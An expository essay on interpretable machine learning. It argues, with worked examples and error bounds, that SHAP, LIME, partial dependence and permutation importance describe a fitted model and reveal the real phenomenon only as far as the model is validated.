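# Whether Explanations of Poorly Validated Models Yield Insight

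## What an explanation of a model can be about

A predictive model is a function that takes in measurements, such as a patient's blood tests, and returns a guess at an outcome, such as whether the patient will survive. Machine-learning algorithms fit such functions to data, and the resulting functions are often accurate but too complicated for anyone to read. Computer scientists and statisticians have therefore built methods that describe which inputs a fitted model's predictions depend on, in which direction, and what change of input would change the output. This field is called explainable AI (XAI) or interpretable machine learning.

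Scientists train models to predict things like crop yields or seasonal rainfall, run explanation methods on them, and report the results as findings about crops or weather. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) observe in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* that researchers often imply such results hold for the world, even though they know the results describe a model. According to an old caution, these findings mean little until somebody has shown that the model is reliable, meaning that it predicts the real process well enough for the purpose at hand.

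### From phenomenon to explanation

The phenomenon is the real process that the scientist wants to understand, and the data are observations of it. The model is a function that an algorithm has fitted to the data to predict new observations. The explanation is a summary of the model. The data may come from the wrong people or the wrong season, the model may fit badly, and the explanation may misdescribe the model. An explanation is faithful if it describes the model correctly, whether or not the model is right about the phenomenon.

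In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) describe a chain of approximations, $f \leftarrow h^* \leftarrow g^*$, in which the explanation $g^*$ approximates the trained model $h^*$, and the model approximates $f$, the true function behind the phenomenon. The explanation is therefore connected to the phenomenon only through the model. Oh and Jin argue that even two good approximations do not establish a claim about mechanism.

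How much of a phenomenon could a model capture at best? Suppose it predicts a number $Y$ from inputs $X$, and its maker scores it by squared error. Then no function of the same inputs can beat

$$m(x) = E[Y \mid X = x],$$

the average outcome among all cases with inputs $x$. Freiesleben and colleagues use this best possible predictor as the hinge between model and phenomenon. If $m$ could not help to answer a question, no model with those inputs can. If $m$ could, then a trained model close to $m$ can answer it approximately, and the remaining problem is to estimate how far off the answer is. Even $m$ contains only associations between inputs and outcome, so a question about causes needs assumptions from somewhere else.

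Their running example is a fictional researcher who uses real school records from Portugal to study how pupils' language skills relate to their mathematics. A straight-line fit predicts a maths grade, on a scale from 0 to 20, of 10.46 plus 0.77 for every point by which the pupil's Portuguese grade exceeds the average. The 10.46 is the prediction for a pupil with average Portuguese, and the 0.77 is the strength of the association, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.91. The researcher then trains a neural network on all the available attributes, and the mean squared error on held-out pupils falls from 16.0 to 8.9. But no weight in the network corresponds to anything in a school. A large weight may raise the prediction, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on all the other weights. She therefore has to treat the whole network as a mapping from inputs to output and use explanation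 methods to probe it from outside.

### Model audit and scientific inference

Probing a model can serve two purposes. A model audit examines what the model does, such as whether it has a bug or relies on an attribute that the law forbids. Scientific inference uses the model as a stand-in for a phenomenon to learn how the phenomenon works. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, an auditor already has the truth, or a norm, and checks the model against it sceptically, while a scientist hopes to learn the truth from the model and therefore has to trust it. They conclude that scientists should audit and improve a model through several rounds before they rely on it for conclusions about the world.

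The two inquiries are easy to confuse because the same plot can serve both. "The Portuguese grade has the largest effect" may be a statement about a neural network or about pupils. Strictly, it is about the network. The glossary in Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues' *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critique of the field by several dozen researchers, notes that "explanation" in XAI generally refers to how a model works, not how the world works. *Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Carriero, de Hond and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point for medicine and classes the methods as tools of description.

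Practice is looser. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) reviewed business papers and found that about 42.5% used explanations as evidence about the data. Lundberg and Lee (2017), who helped build the methods, gave this use some encouragement. They open *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* by listing understanding of the process being modelled among the benefits of interpreting a model's output. The *AI4X Roadmap* (2025), on AI in scientific research, is also hopeful because explanations may suggest new hypotheses, but it warns that they can create an illusion of understanding.

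### The main methods on one small model

The methods are simple enough to work through by hand on a small model. Take an invented one that predicts a pupil's maths grade from the Portuguese grade $x_1$ and the number of days absent $x_2$:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 3 + 0.6\,x_1 - 0.2\,x_2.$$

Suppose the two inputs are independent, Portuguese grades average 12 with a variance of 9, and absences average 5 days with a variance of 36. The average prediction is then 3 + 7.2 − 1 = 9.2. For a pupil with a Portuguese grade of 13 and 10 days of absence, the model predicts 8.8.

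Permutation importance is the rise in a model's error when the values of one input are shuffled among the cases. Shuffling keeps the input's usual spread but removes its connection with the outcome. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) define a version as a ratio, the expected error with the input shuffled divided by the expected error without shuffling. A ratio of 1 means the model does not rely on the input, and a ratio of 2 means shuffling doubles the error. For a linear model with independent inputs and squared error, their formula implies a rise of $2\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y, x)$, where $\beta$ is the input's coefficient and the covariance measures how the true outcome and the input vary together. If the invented model is right about pupils, that covariance is 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 for the Portuguese grade, and the importance is 2 × 0.6 × 5.4 = 6.48.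 The same calculation for absences gives 2.88.

Partial dependence shows how the average prediction changes as one input varies. One sets the Portuguese grade to a value $v$ for every pupil in the data, leaves the absences as they are, averages the predictions, and repeats with the next $v$. Here the result is 3 + 0.6$v$ − 0.2 × 5, or 2 + 0.6$v$, a straight line with slope 0.6. The usual citation is Friedman's *Greedy function approximation* (2001), which presents tools for interpreting boosted decision trees.

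SHAP, the method that Lundberg and Lee introduced, deals with one prediction at a time. It shares out the gap between that prediction and the average prediction among the inputs, by a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings. With $M$ inputs, the SHAP value of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where the sum runs over all sets $S$ of the other inputs and $v(S)$ is the expected prediction for somebody who knows only the inputs in $S$. This amounts to revealing the inputs in every possible order and averaging the steps. For the pupil above there are only two orders. Starting with the Portuguese grade moves the expected prediction from 9.2 to 9.8, and the absences then bring it down to 8.8. Starting with the absences moves it from 9.2 to 8.2, and then up to 8.8. Either way the Portuguese grade contributes +0.6 and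 the absences −1.0.

The steps agree because the model is linear and the inputs are independent. In that case the SHAP value is simply the coefficient times the input's distance from its mean,

$$\phi_j = \beta_j\,(x_j - E[x_j]),$$

and *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) gives the short proof: each input's step has the same size whatever one already knows about the others. The absences dominate this pupil's explanation, although the Portuguese grade has the higher permutation importance, because the pupil is close to average in Portuguese and far from average in attendance.

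LIME also explains single predictions. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure. The program makes many altered copies of the case, collects the model's prediction for each, gives more weight to copies close to the original, and fits a simple model $g$ to the weighted predictions, usually a linear one with few inputs. Formally, it picks the $g$ that minimises

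$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g),$$

the misfit between $g$ and $f$ in the neighbourhood $\pi_x$ of the case, plus a penalty for complexity. The coefficients of $g$ are the explanation. When $f$ is itself linear, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, proved that these coefficients are proportional to the slopes of $f$, so the pupil's explanation has a positive weight for Portuguese and a negative one for absences. The same authors' *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) adds that LIME then ignores any input that the model does not use. Their results have a less welcome side, since bad settings can make LIME miss important inputs, and on models that cut the input space into blocks, as decision trees do, it produces artefacts.

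A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to a case that would bring the model's output to a chosen value $y'$. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) the search takes the form

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x'),$$

where $d$ is a distance between the original case $x$ and the altered case $x'$. In practice one solves for $x'$ and raises $\lambda$ until the prediction is close enough to the target. The suggested distance adds up the changes to the inputs after dividing each by that input's median absolute deviation, its typical distance from its own median, so that a change counts as small if the input varies a lot anyway. Say that the pass mark is 10 and that these deviations are 2 points for the Portuguese grade and 3 days for absences. To lift the pupil's prediction from 8.8 to 10 takes 2 more points in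 Portuguese, a distance of 1, or 6 fewer days of absence, a distance of 2. The counterfactual is therefore a Portuguese grade of 15 instead of 13.

All five answers depend on the coefficients 0.6 and −0.2. A more complicated model would give more interesting answers, but they would still be properties of the fitted function, and four of the five methods do not use any true maths grades in their calculations. If Portuguese grades had no bearing on maths grades and the 0.6 came from an error in the data file, the pupil's SHAP value for Portuguese would still be +0.6, the partial dependence line would have the same slope, and the counterfactual would still be a grade of 15. Permutation importance does depend on true outcomes, and on fresh data it would drop to zero for the Portuguese grade. But it can still give a clear ranking for a model that predicts very badly, because a ratio of 2 can come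 from a small or a huge error before shuffling.

The method works regardless of the model's quality because Ribeiro and colleagues designed it to treat the model as a black box, so that it would work on any classifier, including ones that nobody had invented yet. In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) point out that one can run such methods whatever the model's performance on test data, and that the methods "do not indicate whether something is amiss".

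### Breiman's caution and his positive claim

The caution is older than most of these methods and was first applied to ordinary regression. In *Statistical Modeling* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman criticized colleagues who assumed a simple formula for their data, fitted it, and drew conclusions from the coefficients. Such conclusions, he wrote, "are about the model's mechanism, and not about nature's mechanism", and they may be wrong if the model emulates nature poorly. He called these points truisms and complained that people ignored them. In one of his examples, a study of sex discrimination in university salaries, the gender coefficient was significant at the 5% level. Readers accepted this as strong evidence, although nobody had checked whether a linear formula could have produced the data. The usual checks might not have helped much. When Breiman simulated a regression problem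 with seven inputs, standard tests of fit did not reject a linear model until the nonlinearity was extreme. He preferred to judge a model by how close its output is to nature's output for the same case.

Breiman did not conclude that fitted models teach us nothing about nature. Under the heading "Information from a Black Box" he argued that an accurate algorithmic model, however opaque, can yield better information than a simple model that fits badly. His main medical example concerns 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 measurements on each. Guessing that everyone survives gives an error rate of 20.6%. Logistic regression, the standard simple model for yes-or-no outcomes in medicine, had an error of 17.4%. A random forest, which is a large set of randomised decision trees that vote, had 12.3%. (Breiman averaged both over 100 runs, each with a random tenth of the patients held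 out.)

The most important variables also differed between the two models. Variables 7 and 11 had the largest standardised coefficients in the logistic regression, while 12 and 17 had the highest permutation importance in the forest. Breiman tested how well each pair predicted survival. A logistic regression on 7 and 11 alone had an error of 22.9%, which is worse than guessing that everyone lives. A forest on either 12 or 17 alone had an error of 14.3%, and using both did no better because they are so highly correlated that either can replace the other.

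The evidence points to the fitted model, rather than the explanation method, as the source of the misleading list. The logistic regression was first explained by its coefficients and the other model by shuffling. When Breiman tried shuffling on the logistic regression as well, variables 12 and 17 still failed to reach its top three.

Breiman's general conclusion, that higher accuracy goes with more reliable information about the mechanism, is much broader than this example, and a careful reader might not rely heavily on one small data set. The gap between the two error rates is about eight patients. A logistic regression on variable 12 alone had an error of 15.7%, lower than with all 19 variables, so the full model's weakness probably had less to do with the logistic form than with fitting that many coefficients to 155 people. "Important" here means useful for prediction, and the comparison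 provides no evidence about whether either variable contributes to causing death.

By 2020, researchers in many fields were explaining machine-learning models, and Molnar and colleagues restated Breiman's caution for them. They noted that most explanation methods interpret the model, whereas practitioners often want to learn about the process behind the data, in which case "an interpretation can only be as good as its underlying model". Breiman had worried mainly about models too simple for their data, and Molnar and colleagues added models flexible enough to fit the noise, illustrating both failures with simulations. They also kept his more hopeful claim that if a model approximates the real process closely enough, its interpretation should reveal something about that process.

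### Unreliable models and untested ones

This warning applies to models that may be good as well as to bad ones. An unreliable model predicts the phenomenon badly, and its explanation is likely to mislead anyone who takes it as a finding about the world. With a poorly validated model, nobody has properly tested whether it is reliable. Its explanation may be right, but nobody yet has grounds to believe it.

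Breiman's patient data illustrate both cases. He remarked that if nobody had measured the logistic regression's accuracy, readers might have missed its weakness and accepted its list of variables. The forest would have ranked variables 12 and 17 highest even if nobody had measured its error. But a doctor who saw both lists before the error rates were known would have had no reason to choose the forest's, and might well have chosen the other, since logistic regression was the method doctors knew how to read.

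## How a model's errors reach its explanation

How wrong an explanation can be for a given amount of model error depends on which part of the error one counts and on the explanation method. A few lines of algebra give a limit for several common methods, but there is no limit for gradients.

### Excess error

Let $f$ be a trained model and $m$ the best possible predictor, and let the score be squared error on new cases. The model's miss on one case, $Y - f(X)$, is the sum of $Y - m(X)$ and $m(X) - f(X)$. Squaring this and averaging over all cases gives

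$$E[(Y-f(X))^2] = E[(Y-m(X))^2] + E[(m(X)-f(X))^2] + 2E[(Y-m(X))(m(X)-f(X))].$$

The last term is zero. Among cases with the same inputs, $m(X)-f(X)$ is a fixed number, while $Y-m(X)$ averages to zero because $m$ is the average outcome. Therefore

$$E[(Y-f(X))^2] - E[(Y-m(X))^2] = E[(f(X)-m(X))^2].$$

The left side is the model's excess error, the amount by which it predicts worse than the best possible predictor. The right side is the average squared distance between the two functions. A scientist who explains $f$ would really like to have the explanation of $m$, so this distance is what can spoil the result. The noise, $E[(Y-m(X))^2]$, adds the same amount to every model's total error and does not separate $f$ from $m$. (It does matter indirectly, since a noisy outcome takes more data to learn.)

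Raw accuracy is therefore a poor guide. If one input has variance 1 and a true slope of 1, and the noise has variance 19, the outcome's variance is 20. The input accounts for only 1 of that 20, so no model can reach an R² (the share of the outcome's variance that a model predicts) above 5%. With 10,000 cases, a straight-line fit still estimates the slope with a standard error of about $\sqrt{19/10{,}000} \approx 0.044$, which is small enough to tell a slope of 1 from a slope of 0.8, though many readers would dismiss a model with that R². The fitted line's excess error averages about 0.004, while its total error is about 19. All this assumes that the true relation is a straight line.

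The reverse also happens. Let $Y = x_1 + 0.2\,x_2$ with no noise, where the inputs are independent and each has variance 1. A model that predicts $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$ has an R² of 96%. Its excess error is 0.04, ten times that of the line with an R² of 5%. Any faithful explanation of this model will give $x_2$ no role.

Freiesleben and colleagues therefore warn that a high error need not mean a poor model, because the inputs may contain too little information about the outcome. But nobody can compute the excess error directly, because $m$ is unknown. The total error on test data is an upper limit on it, though a loose one when there is much noise. Subtracting two models' errors on the same cases cancels the noise and gives a lower limit on the worse model's excess error. If its error is higher by 2, its excess error must be at least 2, apart from sampling error.

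### Limits for the common methods

Partial dependence is an average of predictions, which makes it linear in the model: the curve for $f$ minus the curve for $m$ is the curve for $f-m$. With two inputs, the gap at a value $v$ of $x_1$ is

$$PD_f(v) - PD_m(v) = E_{X_2}[f(v,X_2) - m(v,X_2)].$$

The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares. Letting $v$ vary as $x_1$ does in the data,

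$$E_v\bigl[(PD_f(v)-PD_m(v))^2\bigr] \le E_v E_{X_2}\bigl[(f(v,X_2)-m(v,X_2))^2\bigr].$$

If the inputs are independent, pairing each $v$ with a random $X_2$ produces the same mix of cases as the data, so the right side equals the excess error. If a model of school grades then has an excess error of 0.25, its partial dependence curve is off by at most half a grade in root mean square. The curve's error is often smaller, because overpredictions and underpredictions partly cancel. But the limit applies to the curve as a whole, and the curve may be much further off at the ends, where there are few pupils.

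SHAP values are also linear in the model if the background, the set of cases from which the program draws replacement values for inputs, is kept fixed. Let $d_S$ be the average of $f-m$ when the inputs in $S$ keep their values from the case being explained and the rest come from the background. The error in the SHAP value of input $i$ is a weighted average of $d_{S\cup\{i\}} - d_S$ over sets $S$ of the other inputs. If $f$ and $m$ never differ by more than $\varepsilon$ at the points where the program evaluates the model, each $d_S$ lies between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, so the SHAP value is off by at most $2\varepsilon$. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) proves bounds of this kind for SHAP and several related methods.

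The invented pupil of the previous section had a SHAP value of +0.6 for Portuguese. If the model is within half a grade of the best possible predictor everywhere, the error in that value can be as large as 1.0, so even its sign is not certain. A test set also measures the average error, not the largest, but there is a version of the bound for averages. With independent inputs and a background that matches the data, $d_S$ is what remains of $d_{S\cup\{i\}}$ after averaging out input $i$. The mean square of their difference is therefore at most that of $d_{S\cup\{i\}}$, which is at most that of $f-m$. So over many cases, the mean squared error of the SHAP values is at most the excess error.

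Permutation importance is not linear in this way, because it compares the model with true outcomes. But Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2021), in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*, derive a formula for squared error. With independent inputs it says that an input's importance in $m$ exceeds its importance in $f$ by

$$2E\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(m) - \mathrm{Cov}(m,f)\bigr],$$

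where the variance and covariance are over that input while the others stay fixed. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the two importances can then differ by at most $\sqrt{2 \times I \times \text{excess error}}$, where $I$ is the importance in $m$.

In the invented example, the Portuguese grade had an importance of 6.48 and absences had 2.88. An excess error of 1 allows the 6.48 to be off by 3.6, and a smaller excess error is enough to reverse the ranking. If the best possible predictor has coefficients of 0.6 for the Portuguese grade and −0.2 for absences, a model with 0.36 and −0.28 (and an intercept that keeps the average right) has an excess error of only 0.75, but gives the Portuguese grade an importance of 3.9 and absences 4.0. With a noise variance of 8, the test error would rise from 8 to 8.75, which few people would find alarming.

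### Points that the data lack

Independent inputs are rare in practice. When inputs depend on each other, partial dependence still combines every value of one input with every observed value of the others, and some of these combinations hardly ever occur. Molnar and colleagues give the example of a person who is 2 metres tall and weighs 4 kilograms. The right side of the inequality for partial dependence then becomes

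$$E\bigl[(f(X)-m(X))^2\, r(X)\bigr], \qquad r(x) = \frac{p_1(x_1)\,p_2(x_2)}{p(x_1,x_2)},$$

where $p$ is the density of the real cases and $p_1 p_2$ that of the artificial combinations. The limit is now the excess error times the largest value of $r$, and that value may be infinite. Suppose two normally distributed inputs have a correlation of 0.9. A case one standard deviation above average on one and one below on the other is about 3,500 times as common among the artificial combinations as in the data, and further out the ratio grows without end.

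For example, suppose both inputs have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99, with $m = x_1$ and $f = 2x_1 - x_2$. Since $x_1$ and $x_2$ are nearly always close together, $f$ and $m$ nearly agree on real cases, and the excess error is only 0.02. But the partial dependence of $f$ on $x_1$ has slope 2 instead of 1, and its mean squared error is 1, fifty times the excess error. If the correlation were perfect, $f$ would match $m$ on every real case, and so would $11x_1 - 10x_2$, whose partial dependence on $x_1$ has slope 11.

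When inputs are perfectly correlated, even the right answer is unclear, because combinations that never occur have no average outcome. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) makes the general point that the data determine the true partial dependence only if the inputs are independent or if one adds assumptions that determine how the function continues outside the data, such as that it follows a particular formula.

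Permutation importance has the same weakness, since shuffling one column also creates artificial combinations of inputs. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) warns that such methods "can be highly misleading" when inputs depend on each other. Molnar and colleagues add that even if a learning algorithm's predictions are right on average, the importance will be biased if those predictions vary more between training samples at the artificial points than at the real ones. Training doesn't correct the model at the artificial points, because they have no outcomes to learn from. For SHAP, Lin and colleagues show that if most of the evaluated points fall outside the region where two models agree, the guarantee shrinks to almost nothing.

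One remedy is conditional partial dependence, which averages only over realistic combinations of inputs. It replaces the average over all $X_2$ with the average among cases where $x_1$ is $v$. The same inequality then gives a mean squared error of at most the excess error, whether or not the inputs are independent. However, the conditional curve shows what outcome to expect at each value of an input, not what that input adds. If $m = x_1$ and the correlation is 0.9, the conditional curve for $x_2$ has a slope of 0.9, although $m$ does not use $x_2$.

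Another remedy is the accumulated local effects (ALE) plot. It divides an input's range into short intervals and, for the real cases in each, averages how much the prediction changes when the input moves from the interval's lower edge to its upper edge. It then adds up these averages to form a curve. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) notes that the altered cases always stay close to real ones, and builds two importance measures on the same idea. But the accuracy of an ALE curve depends on how the model's error changes over short distances, so a limit on the size of the error is no longer enough to ensure an accurate curve.

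### Gradients

The problem is worst for methods that use the model's gradient, its rate of change at a single point. Adding the term $\varepsilon \sin(x/\varepsilon^2)$ to any model changes no prediction by more than $\varepsilon$, but it changes the gradient by up to $1/\varepsilon$, because the term's derivative is $\cos(x/\varepsilon^2)/\varepsilon$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ therefore lowers the limit on how much the predictions change and raises the limit for the gradient. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the predictions change by at most 0.01 and the gradient by up to 100.

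Real models are seldom this jagged, and assuming smoothness would restore a limit, but low error alone does not justify that assumption. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers altered neural networks so that their gradient explanations showed whatever the researchers wanted. This was possible because the gradients were underdetermined.

LIME lies in between, because it fits a line over a neighbourhood. Take a simple version with one input and bell-shaped weights of standard deviation $s$. An error of at most $\varepsilon$ in the predictions changes the fitted slope by at most about $0.8\,\varepsilon/s$, so a wide neighbourhood protects the slope and a very narrow one does not. (Counterfactual explanations are sensitive in a related way, since a small error can move a decision boundary a long way where the model is nearly flat.)

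### The school grades, step by step

Freiesleben and colleagues turn this kind of reasoning into a procedure for learning about a phenomenon from a model. They use the term "property descriptor" for an explanation method that fits the procedure. In their example, a fictional researcher applies the procedure to her neural network to learn how language skills relate to maths.

She begins with the question and not with a method. In mathematical form, she asks for $E[Y \mid X_p]$, the average maths grade $Y$ among pupils with a given Portuguese grade $X_p$. Next she checks whether the best possible predictor could answer it. That predictor uses all the attributes, but averaging it over the other attributes, as they occur among pupils with that Portuguese grade, gives what she wants:

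$$E[Y \mid X_p] = E[m(X) \mid X_p].$$

So the question can be answered in principle, if she knows how the other attributes vary with the Portuguese grade. A causal question, such as how tutoring in Portuguese would affect a pupil's maths, would have failed at this step.

Her third step is to apply the same averaging to the trained network, which gives the conditional partial dependence. Freiesleben and colleagues require the operation used in this step to be continuous, so that a model close to $m$ gives an answer close to the right one. Conditional averaging is continuous, by the inequality above, but taking a gradient is not, as the sine term shows.

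The fourth step is to estimate the curve from the records she has. There are only 395, with very few at some grades, so she makes six copies of the data, each with the Portuguese grade shifted up or down by 1, 2 or 3 points. She justifies the shifts on the grounds that pupils have good and bad days and teachers mark inconsistently. She then averages the network's predictions at each grade. In the resulting curve, maths grades appear to depend strongly on Portuguese grades only between about 8 and 17. The shifted records are artificial, and a pupil with three extra points and otherwise unchanged attributes may not be realistic. Freiesleben and colleagues accept such data only if expert knowledge supports it.

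Finally, she quantifies the uncertainty, which has two parts. Model error is the distance between the curve for $m$ and the curve for the trained network. Estimation error is the distance between the network's exact curve and the one she computed from a finite number of records. Averaging over more records reduces estimation error but not model error. In the example, most of the uncertainty came from model error. The confidence band was narrow between grades 8 and 17 and wide outside that range, so the apparent flattening at both ends may not be real.

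The drop in test error from 16.0 for the straight line to 8.9 for the network does not show that the network answers this question better. The line's error is at least 7.1 higher than that of the best predictor from all the attributes. But the question concerns the Portuguese grade alone, and a line may be close to the best predictor from that one input even with an error of 16.0, because Portuguese grades leave so much of maths performance undetermined. She could also have averaged the pupils' actual maths grades. Freiesleben and colleagues advise against explaining a model when there is a more reliable way to compute the answer. They consider the approach most useful when the inputs are easy to collect and the outcome is hard to measure.

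### Intervals from refitted models

Model error is difficult to estimate because it involves how the model would have turned out on other data. The method of Molnar and colleagues is to refit it. One draws about 15 training samples from the data, trains a model on each, computes the partial dependence or permutation importance on the cases left out, and averages the results. For $k$ refits, the estimated variance of this average is

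$$\left(\frac{1}{k} + \frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\right)s^2,$$

where $s^2$ is the variance among the refits. The usual formula has only the $1/k$. The extra term is a rough correction for the overlap between the training samples, which makes the refitted models more alike than models from fresh data would be. With 15 refits that each train on 63% of the cases, it makes the interval about three times as wide.

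In simulations with linear models, decision trees and random forests, intervals that should have contained their target 95% of the time did so only 21% to 68% of the time without the correction, and 59% to 99% of the time with it.

But the target in these simulations was the average explanation over many refits, not the explanation of $m$. For linear models with corrected bootstrap samples (samples drawn with replacement), the intervals for partial dependence covered this average about 90% of the time, both on a straight-line relation and on a curved one, where every refit makes the same mistake. Refitting shows how much a model varies, but it cannot reveal an error that all the refits share. The intervals extend to the phenomenon only if the learning algorithm is unbiased, meaning that its models average out to $m$ over many training sets. Freiesleben and colleagues call this assumption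 strong and untestable. It is often false, since many algorithms are designed to have some bias in return for lower variance.

The method works well when the algorithm suits the data. In the published version of the paper, Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023) tested partial dependence on a linear relation with five independent inputs, for which they could calculate the true curves. Intervals from 15 refits had 95% to 97% coverage. Intervals from the models' own variance formulas had only 34% to 71% coverage because they left out the error from averaging over a finite sample.

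The published version also shows that refitting can undermine a plausible finding. A random forest predicts heart disease for 918 patients slightly better than logistic regression does. In a single forest, cholesterol is among the three most important inputs, and a researcher who fit only that forest might well have written about it. After 15 refits, sex and a measurement from an exercise test rank above cholesterol, and only the type of chest pain and the slope of one segment of the electrocardiogram have intervals that exclude zero.

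Later work has extended these intervals and examined the sources of error behind them. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (Heiß, Bögel and colleagues, 2026) splits the error of partial dependence and ALE curves into the bias and variance of the model and the bias and variance of the estimation. It also compares computing the curves on training data with computing them on held-out data. Held-out data is preferable in theory, but in the paper's simulations the difference in bias was negligible, and having more cases mattered more, especially for ALE. Averaging over the models from cross-validation reduced the variance, particularly when the models overfitted.

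In *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, Golchian and Wright (2025) extend the intervals to SHAP and to data with missing values. In one test, they deleted 40% of the values from a data set of 1,599 red wines and filled each gap with the average of its column. The mean squared error of the quality predictions rose only from 0.41 to 0.48, but the estimated importance of alcohol, the top-ranked input, fell sharply.

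### Aiming at the best possible predictor

*xplainfi* (2026), which presents a software package for importance measures, distinguishes three things an importance score may describe: one fitted model, a learning algorithm, or the best possible predictor. Researchers usually estimate importance for the best possible predictor by training the strongest model available and hoping it is close enough. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, show why this approach is not enough for a valid confidence interval, even with a good model.

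Their target is the mean absolute or mean squared SHAP value of $m$, the usual summary of how important an input is overall. Substituting $f$ for $m$ biases this summary by an amount roughly proportional to the distance between them. An ordinary confidence interval narrows in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the distance would have to shrink faster than that for the bias to become negligible by comparison. This is generally impossible even when one knows the right formula. For a flexible model, the distance may shrink only like $n^{-1/4}$, in which case more data would narrow the interval faster than it reduced the bias. With 10,000 cases, and ignoring constants, the interval would be about 0.01 wide and the bias would be about 0.1.

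Whitehouse and colleagues add correction terms that cancel the proportional part of the error. The remaining error consists of products of two errors, such as 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which can shrink fast enough. They prove that the corrected estimate then has a valid confidence interval in large samples. Unlike refitting, this does not require an unbiased algorithm, but the models must converge on $m$ fast enough.

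It also requires that the ratio $r$, which multiplied the error of partial dependence, not be too extreme. The average over the data of $r$ raised to a power slightly above 2 must be finite. Whitehouse and colleagues call this condition mild, but for two normally distributed inputs, a direct calculation shows that the average of $r^2$ is already infinite at a correlation of 0.5. Correlations that high are common in medical and social data.

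## Overfitted, misspecified and weakly predictive models

Nobody knows the true relation between inputs and outcome in a real data set in advance, so it is hard to tell how wrong a poor model's explanation is. In a simulation, the researcher chooses that relation and can check the explanation against it. Most simulations support the caution against relying on explanations of poor models, but in one set of experiments some weak models still ranked their inputs correctly.

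### Explanations of noise

Molnar and colleagues generated 20 inputs and an outcome as independent random numbers, so no input could help predict the outcome. The best possible prediction was therefore always the average outcome. They trained boosted trees, a model that adds up many small decision trees, on a small sample with the software's default settings. The model overfitted, learning chance patterns in the sample that do not recur in new data.

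The SHAP summary showed that the model relied on many of the inputs, while permutation importance on test data was close to zero for all 20. Both results are correct, because the model uses those inputs but they don't help it predict new cases, so shuffling them hardly affects its performance. A scientist who read the SHAP plot as a finding about the outcome would wrongly conclude that these inputs influence it.

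The correct model here is a constant, whose SHAP values are all zero, so every nonzero value in that plot is error. The test error shows the problem, since it is higher than the error from predicting the average every time. Permutation importance computed on the training data would be just as misleading, because the trees have partly memorised those outcomes and shuffling a feature would raise the error.

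Real data sets usually contain some signal among the noise, which makes the problem harder to spot. In *A Tutorial on Best Practices and Pitfalls in Applying Machine Learning*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) demonstrate the problem for environmental scientists by adding noise variables to a small data set. The model fitted its training data well but did worse on new data, and it gave some of the noise variables noticeable importance. The SHAP explanations accurately reflected the model, including its spurious patterns.

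Sample size matters so much because chance correlations are larger in small samples. With 50 cases, the largest correlation between an outcome and any of 20 irrelevant inputs is typically about 0.3, compared with about 0.03 with 5,000 cases. A flexible model will use a chance correlation of 0.3, and an explanation of the model cannot be used to tell it from a real correlation of the same size. Yan and colleagues therefore want models to be evaluated before they are interpreted, and suggest comparing each input's importance on training and test data.

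A model can also score well overall but perform poorly on the cases that matter. In another of their demonstrations, the data follow a strong, smooth trend over time, and a model that uses only the date achieves a high R². Its accuracy drops substantially on the subset with high values, which is often what an environmental scientist cares about. No explanation of that model could reveal what drives the peaks, because the date is its only input.

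### A straight line and a curved relation

Overfitting is one way to miss the best possible predictor. The other is misspecification, where the model's form or inputs cannot represent the relation at all. Molnar and colleagues compared the two on an outcome that they generated as

$$Y = X_1^2 + X_2 - 5X_1X_2 + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is noise and a third input, $X_3$, plays no part. They fitted a linear model, a random forest and a support vector machine (here a method that fits smooth, curved functions), and set each model's partial dependence curves against the true ones.

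The linear model had a high error on both training and test data, and its curves were straight lines. The forest had a low training error and a much higher test error. Its curves were noisy, especially at the ends of each input's range. The support vector machine had low errors on both, and its curves came closest to the truth.

How badly can a straight line mislead here? Suppose that the inputs are independent and run evenly from −1 to 1. The product $X_1X_2$ then averages out, and the true partial dependence curves are

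$$PD_1(v) = v^2, \qquad PD_2(v) = v + \tfrac{1}{3}, \qquad PD_3(v) = \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

The best straight line through $v^2$ on this range is flat, so a linear model's coefficient for $X_1$ would be close to zero regardless of the amount of data. $X_1$ would therefore have a flat curve, negligible SHAP values and no permutation importance, just like the irrelevant $X_3$.

The usual comparison of training and test error reveals the forest's overfitting but not the linear model's poor fit, because the linear model predicts equally badly on both sets of data. Refitting the linear model would not reveal the problem either. Somebody would have to fit a more flexible model and find that it predicts better.

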